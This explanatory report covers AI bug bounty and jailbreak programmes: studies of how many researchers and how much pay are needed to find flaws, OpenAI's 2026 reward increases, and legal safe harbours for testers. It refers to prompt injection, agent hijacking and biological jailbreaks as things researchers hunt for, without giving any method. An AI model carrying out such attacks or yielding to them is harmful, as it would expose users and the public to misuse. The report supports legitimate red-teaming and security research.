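The study also estimates that if programmes had multiplied along with researchers, and the paid share of valid reports had stayed at its 2019 level, researchers would have found more than twice as many distinct vulnerabilities as they did. This is probably too optimistic, since it assumes the newcomers would have done as well on new targets as on familiar ones. But even a much smaller gain would support the paper's main point, that the platform was short of places to search.

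### Why more people can still find proportionally more bugs

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne that published their rewards, using data up to February 2016. Across these programmes, the number of bugs rose slightly faster than the number of researchers:

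number of bugs ∝ (number of researchers)^1.10

A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs, but in the model each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

The two results are compatible because the model estimates the chance of finding one flaw, while the study counts all the bugs found in programmes of very different sizes. Suppose that a small product has 20 flaws and that each of 10 researchers has a 5 percent chance of finding any one of them. Together they will find about eight. If a larger product has 30 such flaws and 20 researchers, they will find about 19. The larger product has twice as many researchers and 2.4 times as many findings, even though the chance of finding any particular flaw rises only from 40 to 64 percent.

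Maillart and colleagues favour another explanation, that each researcher has a different combination of skills and can find bugs others overlook. The model leaves this out by giving everyone the same p. But a newcomer who understands how an AI agent handles email may have a good chance of finding a flaw that 50 web specialists have almost no chance of finding.

The study can't show that recruiting more researchers causes discoveries to rise faster than the number of researchers. Large companies with complicated products attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. The data also come from published rewards, so they probably omit people who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs is bound to rise roughly in line with the number of people. A developer would be unwise to expect that doubling its pool of researchers would more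 than double its findings.

The same paper has better evidence on why a programme needs new people. Researchers rarely found many bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues estimated the incentive to continue by multiplying how often researchers reached a given number of bugs by the total reward for that many. Within one programme, this expected payoff was about 65 percent lower at ten bugs than at one, but across all programmes together it was about 55 percent higher, so researchers did better by moving between programmes. The calculation leaves out the effort of searching. If later bugs take longer to find, including that effort would make staying in one programme look worse.

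The rate of discovery also fell by about 60 percent for each tenfold increase in the time since a programme's launch. The paper therefore recommends that programmes put more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping successful ones. That advice seems too strong for a product that takes months to learn, but it is sensible for one whose regular researchers have run out of ideas.

#### Opening a private programme

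Making a private programme public can bring in new researchers. Zrahia and colleagues compared 86 Bugcrowd programmes that did this with programmes that stayed private. Going public added about 23 reports a week, including six distinct vulnerabilities and seven duplicates, along with ten new researchers. Reviewers therefore read about four more reports for each additional vulnerability, which many developers would consider worthwhile.

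Activity rose sharply when programmes opened to the public and began to fall back after three or four weeks, though these programmes still did better afterwards than those that stayed private. The companies chose when to open, and some may have done so just as they launched a new product or expanded the scope, which would have attracted reports anyway. Programmes that opened later in their lives gained more. A developer could therefore start with invited experts and open the programme once they are finding little new, provided that it has enough reviewers to handle the first month of public reports.

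### Competition between programmes

If researchers do better by moving between programmes, a new programme may draw them away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues tested this with a regression of each programme's monthly reports on the number of new launches, controlling for the programme's age, average reward and web traffic. Each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports a month for an existing programme. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. This may be because the researchers most willing to move had already left the older programmes.

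Sridhar and Ng doubted this result because companies might launch programmes when they see existing ones receiving many reports. The objection to the method is fair, but this bias would make launches coincide with high numbers of reports, so it would tend to hide a drop in reports to existing programmes rather than create the appearance of one.

Their study used HackerOne data from August 2014 to January 2020 and included private programmes. To isolate the effect of programme launches, they used the number of data breaches made public in the United States over the previous nine months. They assumed that news of breaches prompts companies to start programmes but does not otherwise affect how many reports existing programmes receive. The second assumption is debatable, since the same news might inspire researchers to search harder. They found that launches had no statistically significant effect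 on reports to existing programmes, and suggested that HackerOne had recruited enough new researchers, or persuaded existing ones to work more, to keep up with demand.

The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a serious loss. The point estimate is that ten launches in a month would reduce an existing programme's valid reports by about 0.7, when the median programme received four. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 0.9. Sridhar and Ng warn that platforms could eventually exhaust the supply of capable people, after which new programmes would take more from old ones.

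Programmes also compete through pay. Wang and colleagues found that when Google raised its rewards, it attracted new top researchers as well as redirecting the attention of veterans. Google may have drawn some of those newcomers away from other companies' programmes.

None of these studies covers AI flaws. Competition for researchers is probably weaker for prompt injection, which many web security researchers could learn to find, than for biological jailbreaks, which require knowledge that few of them have. Even if only 30 people can find biological jailbreaks well, a new programme could be worth opening if they would otherwise run out of things to find, or if a flaw in the new developer's model is more dangerous than one in the models they already test.

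### What a programme would have to measure

A developer can't judge whether its pool is large enough from the number of researchers alone, because the number needed depends on how hard the flaws are to find and how differently people search. The share of duplicate reports is also hard to interpret. A high share might mean that the pool has searched the product thoroughly, or that everyone is using the same tool. A low share might mean that there are too few researchers, or that the product has so many flaws that they seldom find the same one.

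To interpret these figures, a developer would need to track several things together:

- How many people searched and for how long, including those who found nothing. A developer that gives researchers test accounts could estimate this from their activity.
- How many distinct flaws they found each month, by severity and type.
- How many reports were duplicates, and when they arrived. Duplicates on the same day suggest shared tools, while duplicates weeks later suggest slow repairs.
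- How many distinct flaws came from new researchers, and whether those people returned.
- What methods and tools people used, which the report form could ask in one line.
- How much researchers earned per hour, and how long reviewers took to reply.

The first of these matters most when nobody finds anything. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model has a flaw as hard to find as the harder one in the table. If 100 people search independently and find nothing, the developer should lower that estimate only to 38 percent. If the flaw were as easy to find as the easier one, the same result would lower the estimate to less than 1 percent.

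A developer can estimate p, the chance that one researcher finds a given flaw, by planting a harmless flaw in a test version of its product. If four of the 80 people who search find it, p is about 0.05 for flaws of that difficulty, and a group of 80 has a 98 percent chance of finding each one. The estimate will be too high if the planted flaw is easier to find than the real ones.

A developer can also use duplicates to estimate how many flaws remain, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. It divides its researchers into two random groups that don't share findings. If one group finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If both groups use the same tools, though, their lists will overlap more, and the developer will underestimate how many flaws remain.

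## Does higher pay bring in more researchers?

Developers raise rewards in the hope that more people will look for flaws or that the same people will look harder. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of supply, which for a bounty is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in pay. If a developer doubles its rewards and receives 20 percent more reports, the elasticity is 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means that reports grow faster than pay.

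Comparing programmes that pay more with those that pay less is a poor way to estimate how pay affects participation. Companies that pay more may also have more complicated products, and a company may raise its rewards because it is receiving fewer reports. The best evidence comes from a single large increase in rewards at Google, and it concerns conventional security vulnerabilities.

### Google's increase of July 2024

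Google had hardly changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the top posted reward, for an attack that runs the attacker's code on Google's servers, from $31,337 to $101,010. The reward for running code in a victim's browser through an ordinary Google application rose from about $3,100 to $10,000, while rewards for the least important products changed little.

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months starting in July. They excluded bugs from grants and live events, which often target top researchers. They also tracked two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software, whose posted rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. If general publicity had sent more people to Google, reports to these programmes should have risen too.

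| | Main programme, rewards raised | Two programmes, rewards unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs a month, before | 35.4 | 14.9 |
| Bugs a month, after | 48.3 | 16.5 |
| Change in bugs | +37% | +11% |
| Average payment per bug, before | $1,507 | $1,783 |
| Average payment per bug, after | $4,175 | $3,142 |
| Elasticity (95% confidence interval) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The main programme received an average of 12.9 more bugs a month after the pay increase. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the underlying rate had stayed the same. But comparing averages can't separate the effect of higher pay from growth that was already under way.

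The team used a regression discontinuity design to estimate the immediate effect of the higher rewards. They fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then measured the gap between the lines at the changeover. If everything else was changing smoothly, that gap is the effect of the higher rewards. It was 13.1 bugs a month, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 28.6, so the data are consistent with no effect.

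The study had only six months of data after the increase. Its design was also meant to detect a sudden jump, whereas someone who started searching in July might need months to find anything. The team therefore also tested for a change in slope, which would pick up a gradual response. The monthly count seemed to grow faster after July, by about 3.7 bugs each month, but again the interval includes zero.

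The rise in the total also depends on counting Google Cloud bugs. In October 2024 Google gave Cloud its own programme with similar rewards, and the main analysis counts the two together. When the team removed all Cloud bugs, which had made up about 40 percent of the programme, the total no longer rose. Publicity for the Cloud programme may have attracted reports, or a large grant in December may have drawn the best researchers away from everything else. Either way, the 37 percent rise is weak evidence that higher pay increases the overall number of bugs found.

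The elasticity of 0.21 could be too high or too low. It is calculated as if the pay rise caused all the growth, and subtracting the 11 percent growth in the two comparison programmes would lower it to about 0.15. But it could be too low because Wang and colleagues measured pay by the average amount Google paid, which depends on what people find as well as on posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, that average rose by 76 percent with no change in posted rewards. If pay for a comparable bug in the main programme rose by 100 percent instead of 177, the elasticity would be 0.37, which is still low.

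### The bugs Google most wanted

The response to higher pay was much stronger for some valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues identified these in three ways: by the severity reviewers assigned, whether they marked the report as exceptional, and how sensitive the affected product was.

| Type of bug | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
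| Reports of exceptional merit | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Most sensitive targets | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Another version of the paper gives 0.24 for severe bugs and 1.34 for exceptional reports. The second figure is uncertain, because it changed between versions and the interval already included a response less than proportional to pay.

The estimate for the most sensitive targets is imprecise because it rests on about six bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after. The rate rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, or by 900 percent, while the average payment rose by 124 percent, and 900 ÷ 124 is about 7.2. With three early bugs instead of six, the same calculation would give about 15, and with nine it would give about 4.6. The team calculated the interval by drawing 500 random samples from its data, in which some bugs appear several times and others not at all.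 Because there were so few early bugs, the estimate varied widely between samples.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The interval's lower bound is 2.2, and the discontinuity test found a significant jump of about two such bugs a month. However, Google changed its product categories when it raised the rewards. The old top category was applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, and the new one covers certain domains and any flaw with global impact. If reviewers had sorted the earlier bugs into the old categories, relabelling would account for some of the rise. Relabelling wouldn't explain why exceptional reports also rose, from 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

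Reports of severe bugs were hardly more responsive to higher pay than bug reports in general. A plausible reason is that researchers can choose which product to attack but have much less control over how serious a flaw they find.

### Few newcomers, but some very good ones

The number of people sending Google their first report each month did not rise noticeably after the pay increase. Most newcomers never find a real bug, and the number who found one within six months grew only a little. Yet newcomers found an unusually large share of the bugs, because a small group of them was very productive. They were new to this Google programme, or at least had not reported to it since 2018, but they may have been experienced researchers who had worked for other companies.

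Existing researchers found fewer bugs in total than before, as usually happens when some of them stop taking part. But they found more in the most sensitive products and wrote more exceptional reports. The share of all bugs found in ordinary Google applications fell from about 29 to 14 percent, even though rewards for those bugs had also risen. This suggests that researchers moved to the more sensitive products. The elasticity for sensitive targets therefore includes effort taken from other targets, so it can be far higher than the elasticity for the whole programme.

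The same may be true between companies. Wang and colleagues knew of no major increase in rewards at competing programmes during the study, so Google's rewards rose relative to theirs. A company that raised its rewards at the same time as its rivals might see a weaker response.

The main results stop at the end of 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs became widespread. The total kept growing in 2025, but by then OpenAI, Apple and others had raised their rewards, and Google had added AI products to one of the comparison programmes. Bugs in the most sensitive products tapered off later that year, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. If AI tools make finding bugs much faster, the 2024 elasticities may no longer apply.

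### The lower estimate from HackerOne

In their study of HackerOne, Sridhar and Ng estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to pay was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. They related each programme's valid reports in a month to the logarithm of its average bounty, controlling for factors such as the programme's age and the company's revenue. The coefficient on pay was 0.79, so doubling the bounty was associated with 0.79 × ln 2, or about half an additional valid report a month. The median programme received four valid reports a month, which gives an elasticity of 0.79 ÷ 4, or about 0.2. When they allowed for fixed differences between programmes, the coefficient fell to 0.68 and the elasticity to about 0.17.

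They think these estimates are probably too low because their data did not include each bug's severity. Severe bugs earn higher bounties but take longer to find. In a month when researchers report two severe bugs instead of six minor ones, the average bounty is high and the count is low, so pay appears to have little effect.

The two studies found that pay has a similar effect on the total number of bugs reported (0.1 to 0.2 at HackerOne and 0.21 at Google). They seem to conflict only because Wang and colleagues could analyse the most valuable bugs separately. Managers at HackerOne told Sridhar and Ng that inexperienced researchers respond least to pay because they want exposure, while the best respond more because they have other opportunities. Google's results fit that account. A typical HackerOne programme, with a median bounty of $367, would attract fewer of the specialists who respond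 to a $100,000 prize.

Ng worked at HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that small companies can attract researchers without paying much. But their results also suggest that pay explains little of the difference in how many reports programmes receive. Their model explained less than 4 percent of the variation in monthly reports before allowing for fixed differences between programmes, even with revenue, industry and public profile included.

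### What an additional bug costs

When the elasticity is low, a general pay rise is an expensive way to get more bugs, because the developer also pays more for the ones it would have received anyway. For a small increase,

cost of one additional bug = reward × (1 + 1 ÷ elasticity)

With a reward of $1,000 and an elasticity of 0.2, an additional bug costs $6,000. With an elasticity of 2, it costs $1,500.

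Google's averages imply that its monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the higher rewards brought in all 12.9 additional bugs, each cost roughly $11,500, nearly eight times the old average payment. That is expensive for a routine flaw but cheap for one that would let an attacker take over Google accounts. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to raise rewards only for the flaws it most wants to find.

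### What researchers want besides money

Researchers put money first, though only by a small margin. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 bounty hunters to list everything that influenced them. They then had 159 people rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 participants about the reasons behind the answers.

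From the ratings, the team gave each factor a worth, π, which determines how often people would prefer it to another:

chance of preferring A to B = π(A) ÷ [π(A) + π(B)]

Among the benefits of bounty work, money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and helping others 0.062. Based on these scores, a respondent would prefer money to learning only 53 percent of the time, and to helping others about 75 percent of the time. Reputation ranked above only non-cash rewards such as merchandise. This is surprising, because platforms rank researchers by reputation and award points for unpaid duplicates.

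When choosing between programmes, researchers rated scope (0.156) above the expected reward (0.120) and the table of rewards by type of bug (0.117). The survey divided pay into two factors, so it may understate how much pay matters as a whole. The interviews help explain why scope rated higher. Most interviewees preferred a broad scope because it gave them more places to find bugs, and seven said the published table was a poor guide to what they would earn.

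Interviewees also differed in which rewards mattered to them. Three who specialised in severe bugs cared about the top rewards. Another three looked mainly at the rewards for minor and moderate bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one, so a higher maximum gives them little reason to take part.

The survey team recruited most of the 159 respondents from people who already had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, so the survey missed anyone whom low pay had kept out altogether. Of the 115 who gave their income from bounties, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year.

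Eighteen of the 24 interviewees said they learned by reading others' published reports. Private AI jailbreak programmes usually require participants to keep their findings secret, so newcomers have little to study, and the developer may have to offer more money to make up for it.

### OpenAI's increase of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger change to its security bounty. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

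The $172,000 maximum comes from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for loyal researchers. The published total implies that the highest loyalty level is worth another 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

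Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the $172,000 reward is OpenAI's example of what a researcher could earn, not a sum it had paid. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three multipliers applied. A newcomer who found the same flaw in an older feature would get at most $34,500, even with an excellent report.

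The base reward for exceptional flaws had already been $100,000 since March 2025, so the increases for other serious flaws probably matter more than the new maximum. They raise the pay for flaws that a skilled researcher can realistically hope to find. The loyalty bonus is harder to justify on Google's evidence, because it pays newcomers the least, and attracting productive newcomers was one of the main gains from Google's increase. It may still be worthwhile if it stops experienced researchers from leaving.

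OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. These payments can't encourage work already done, but they reassure researchers that they won't lose money by reporting a flaw just before a pay rise, which removes a reason to delay reports.

It will be difficult to tell whether the increase in base rewards brings in more researchers. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes a partnership, announced alongside the increase, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems help OpenAI search its own systems. If they find flaws first, outside reports could fall even if more people are looking. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for new features, which could raise the number of reports regardless of the base rewards.

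OpenAI's previous increase is also hard to interpret. After it raised the maximum reward fivefold in March 2025, the number of rewarded reports a year roughly doubled. Dividing the 100 percent rise in reports by the 400 percent rise in the maximum gives 0.25, which is close to Google's elasticity, but most rewards were far below the maximum and OpenAI was adding products at the same time.

### The cost of testing

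Researchers respond to what they expect to keep after expenses. Testing a website usually takes time but little money, while testing an AI agent can involve hundreds of paid runs. OpenAI's rule that an agent hijacking must succeed at least half the time raises the cost, because researchers must repeat an attack to measure its success rate. OpenAI also rejects safety issues that are easy to find or already widely known (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026), so an inexpensive search is less likely to earn a reward.

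Suppose a researcher has a 10 percent chance of earning $7,500, the top reward in OpenAI's safety programme, so the expected reward is $750. If the search takes 20 hours that the researcher values at $30 each, plus 300 agent runs at $1 each, it costs $900 and isn't worth starting. If the developer provides the runs free, the cost falls to $600 and the search becomes worthwhile. The costs and the chance of success in this example are invented.

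A researcher with a one in ten chance of receiving the reward gains as much, on average, from $300 in free credits as from a $3,000 increase in the reward. The two options also have the same expected cost for the developer if it bears the full price of the credits, but providing them probably costs it less. Free credits also suit students and others who can't afford to lose $300 on a failed search. Some people will use the credits for something else, so the developer needs to monitor how they are spent.

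Developers already cover some of these costs. Anthropic gives participants in its jailbreak programme free access to the model, and OpenAI offered small grants of API credits alongside its 2025 increase, as eWeek reported. OpenAI's larger cybersecurity grants had attracted more than a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). Many more people evidently wanted advance funding than received it, although some applications may have been weak.

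Setting up a test also takes time. In the first survey by Akgul and colleagues, 12 of the 56 respondents listed menial work, such as creating test accounts and getting past CAPTCHAs, as a problem. A developer that supplied ready-made accounts, with a fake inbox for an agent to read, would save every researcher that preparation.

### Pay for model-safety flaws

No comparable study has measured how pay affects the supply of reports about model-safety flaws. The closest case is OpenAI's biological jailbreak programme. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reported that the company doubled the top reward at the same time as it made the programme permanent and moved testing to a newer model. Even if OpenAI published the number of applicants before and after these changes, the figures would not show how many people applied because of the higher reward.

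Higher pay could increase participation more for prompt injection than for conventional bugs, since many web security researchers could switch to it from other work. The increase could be smaller for biological jailbreaks, because newcomers can't acquire the necessary expertise within a few months, even for a larger prize.

Higher pay for security flaws may draw researchers away from safety work. OpenAI's top reward for a security flaw is now about 23 times the top reward in its public safety programme, so someone who can find both kinds of flaw in an agent has good reason to concentrate on security. Specialists in model behaviour may not switch, though. At Google, only a handful of researchers moved between programmes covering different kinds of software, and the pay rise did not change that.

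A developer could get a better answer by raising rewards for some randomly chosen types of model-safety flaw for six months and leaving the rest unchanged. It would also have to check whether reports on the unchanged types fell. If they did, the higher rewards would have drawn some researchers away from those types, and the change in total reports would show how much new work the money had bought.

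## Does legal risk keep researchers away?

Even when the reward is good, a researcher may choose not to test a model if they could lose their account or be sued. AI developers have suspended the accounts of people doing good-faith research. Researchers also fear lawsuits and prosecutions over AI testing, but few, if any, are documented, although companies have threatened and sued conventional security researchers. It is much less clear how many people these risks keep away.

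### What can happen to a tester

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, such as getting them to produce hate speech. Under its terms of service, violating that policy is a breach of contract, and the developer can close the user's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models, including jailbreaking. A researcher can therefore break the contract by carrying out such a test.

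#### Account suspensions

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what led to them. The case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company also blocks the old credit card and email address.

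Account suspensions may well deter more research than lawsuits do, because they are more likely. As an invented example, suppose a university researcher has a 2 percent chance of losing an account that other projects depend on, which would cost $50,000 in delayed work, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lawsuit costing $500,000. The expected cost is $1,000 from the suspension and $50 from the lawsuit. For an amateur who would lose only a $200 subscription, the same risk of suspension has an expected cost of $4. Many people will fear a lawsuit more than its expected cost would justify, but the difference in what they could lose from a suspension might make a professional with a long-term research programme more cautious than someone who jailbreaks chatbots for fun.

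#### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows a company to sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. It is unclear how far this applies to a person who has a valid account but types a prompt the company has forbidden. The closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give is the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI, to which OpenAI responded in part by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself and had not sued anyone for testing, but a researcher could still reasonably worry about a company that describes probing its model as hacking.

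Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an anti-circumvention law, poses a separate risk because it allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In an AI system, those measures might include an account login or, more doubtfully, a safeguard that blocks certain prompts. AI testers have so far only feared such lawsuits, but the law hampered conventional security researchers enough that they sought an exemption.

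Some violations of both laws are crimes. Under section 1201, criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A bounty could look like private financial gain, though a prosecutor would struggle with a case where the company had invited the test and offered the bounty.

#### Secrecy agreements and illegal evidence

The non-disclosure agreements in Anthropic's and OpenAI's private jailbreak programmes do constrain researchers. Someone who broke one by publishing a finding could lose the reward or their place in the programme, and might be sued for breach of contract. Researchers fear such a lawsuit, but there is no documented case of one against an AI researcher.

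For some material, such as child sexual abuse images, creating or keeping the evidence is an offence. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly getting a model, especially an image or video model, to generate certain content can be illegal in some places, whatever the tester's purpose. They cite no prosecution of an AI researcher for this, but a developer's promise not to sue would not prevent the state from prosecuting.

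### The proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI developers voluntarily promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to close their accounts. The two promises are separate because a company that doesn't sue can still close the account of everyone who tests its safeguards.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would:

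- make no claim under section 1201
- treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
- waive any terms of service that would otherwise forbid the research
- make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else sued

The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, and would not restrict research because the findings might hurt the company. The developer would also run a research access programme with independent and timely review, let suspended researchers appeal, and reinstate those it had wrongly penalised.

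In return, researchers would keep to the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would also keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Both promises would apply to any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, so they would cover model-safety flaws. Most existing safe harbours covered only conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They are right, because a researcher most needs protection when the company dislikes the findings, which is also when the company has most reason to doubt the researcher's motives.

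#### Would bad actors claim good faith?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour gives malicious users no more freedom than they already have, a view they take from an earlier proposal for social media research. They say the protection depends on what people do, which the company or a court can judge afterwards. A person caught trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, but would not qualify if they had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules.

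The reply is persuasive about lawsuits, because a company loses little by waiting to see whether a report arrives before suing. It is weaker for suspensions, because if someone seems to be getting a model's help with a pathogen, the developer can't wait 90 days to learn their intentions before acting.

Suspended users can also abuse the appeals process by falsely claiming to be researchers. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to researchers. If all 50 appeal and 5 percent of the others make the false claim, only about one appeal in 11 will be genuine. The developer would need evidence that is hard to invent afterwards, such as a research plan filed before the test began.

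Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour, and they suggest two solutions. The first is to let universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The second is a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. Of the seven companies they examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of having an appeals process.

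Advance approval would suit academics, whose institutions can vouch for them. It would do less for amateurs and independent bounty hunters, who submit a large share of ordinary bug reports. The paper acknowledges that developers could also choose only a few partners or exclude their critics. An appeals process is open to everyone but helps only after a researcher has lost access, so a developer would probably need both advance approval and appeals.

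### What the American authorities protect

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety.

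Testing whether a prompt injection can leak a customer's email fits that definition well, but testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon may not, because nobody's account or data is at risk. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI. The policy concerns only criminal charges, so it does not stop a company from suing.

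The U.S. Copyright Office considered AI research more directly in 2024. Every three years it reviews requests for exemptions from section 1201, and researchers had asked for one that would let them study harmful or undesirable output from generative AI, including biased, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing material. Opponents called the request too broad and premature, and argued that the researchers had not shown which technical measures they would need to bypass.

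The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research but might apply to certain prompts. It also accepted academics' statements that the law had a "chilling effect" on their work.

The Office still recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office reasoned mainly that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not solve them. That seems right about suspensions, because a company that can close an account for any breach of its terms doesn't need copyright law to stop a researcher. But the refusal did not reduce any fear the law itself causes, including among people whose work it probably doesn't cover.

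In the same decision, the U.S. Copyright Office renewed the existing exemption for security research. The exemption requires researchers to work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the system's owner or operator. Someone testing a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers would generally need that permission, so the exemption is little help if the developer refuses.

The next review is under way, and on 28 October 2026 the Office proposed renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which is in doubt. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for supporters of new or expanded exemptions to submit evidence. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In 2024, the Office and the Librarian both suggested that Congress deal with AI research, which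 would remove the need to reargue the case every three years.

### What companies promise

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected. A graduate student writing a paper on a jailbreak would probably qualify, but the work of someone who found the same jailbreak at home might not count as academic research.

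Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing information systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, as CyberScoop reported in January 2026. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that the flaw exists. That limit suits a test for leaked data, which can stop as soon as one harmless record appears, but is harder to apply to a universal jailbreak, which a researcher has to try on many harmful questions to show that it is universal. Anthropic also invites people to report model-safety problems by email, but this invitation does not in itself authorise the testing behind a report.

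Other companies use similarly narrow wording. IBM (2025) protects testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", a phrase close to the Justice Department's. GitHub promises not to sue or notify law enforcement over good-faith violations of its policy, which it wrote to encourage people to disclose security vulnerabilities. GitHub also gives researchers a limited exemption from its site rules.

GitHub's terms also address the risk that another company affected by a flaw might sue the researcher. GitHub may share details of a report that don't identify the researcher, but only after the other company promises not to take legal action. This rule would be useful for AI products, since a flaw in a coding assistant may lie partly in another developer's model.

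Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Several of them had also written the 2024 proposal, so they were judging companies against their own standard. But the wording of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies supports their conclusion, since neither company clearly protects everyone who looks for model-safety flaws.

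#### HackerOne's terms for AI research

The broadest promise so far is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which the bounty platform HackerOne introduced on 20 January 2026 and which its customers can choose to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if others make claims against them.

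HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page lists model behaviour, unintended outputs and safety bypasses among the things researchers may test, so the terms clearly cover model-safety flaws. They also meet the main demand of the 2024 proposal, because a company may not decide alone that someone acted in bad faith or withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in security research. This could be difficult for jailbreaks, because AI researchers have fewer settled norms.

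HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, which covers conventional systems such as a chatbot's website, by default in every new programme. A company has to opt in to the AI version, which protects people who jailbreak the chatbot itself. Opting in doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could agree not to sue people for testing its chatbot's safeguards and still refuse to pay for what they found.

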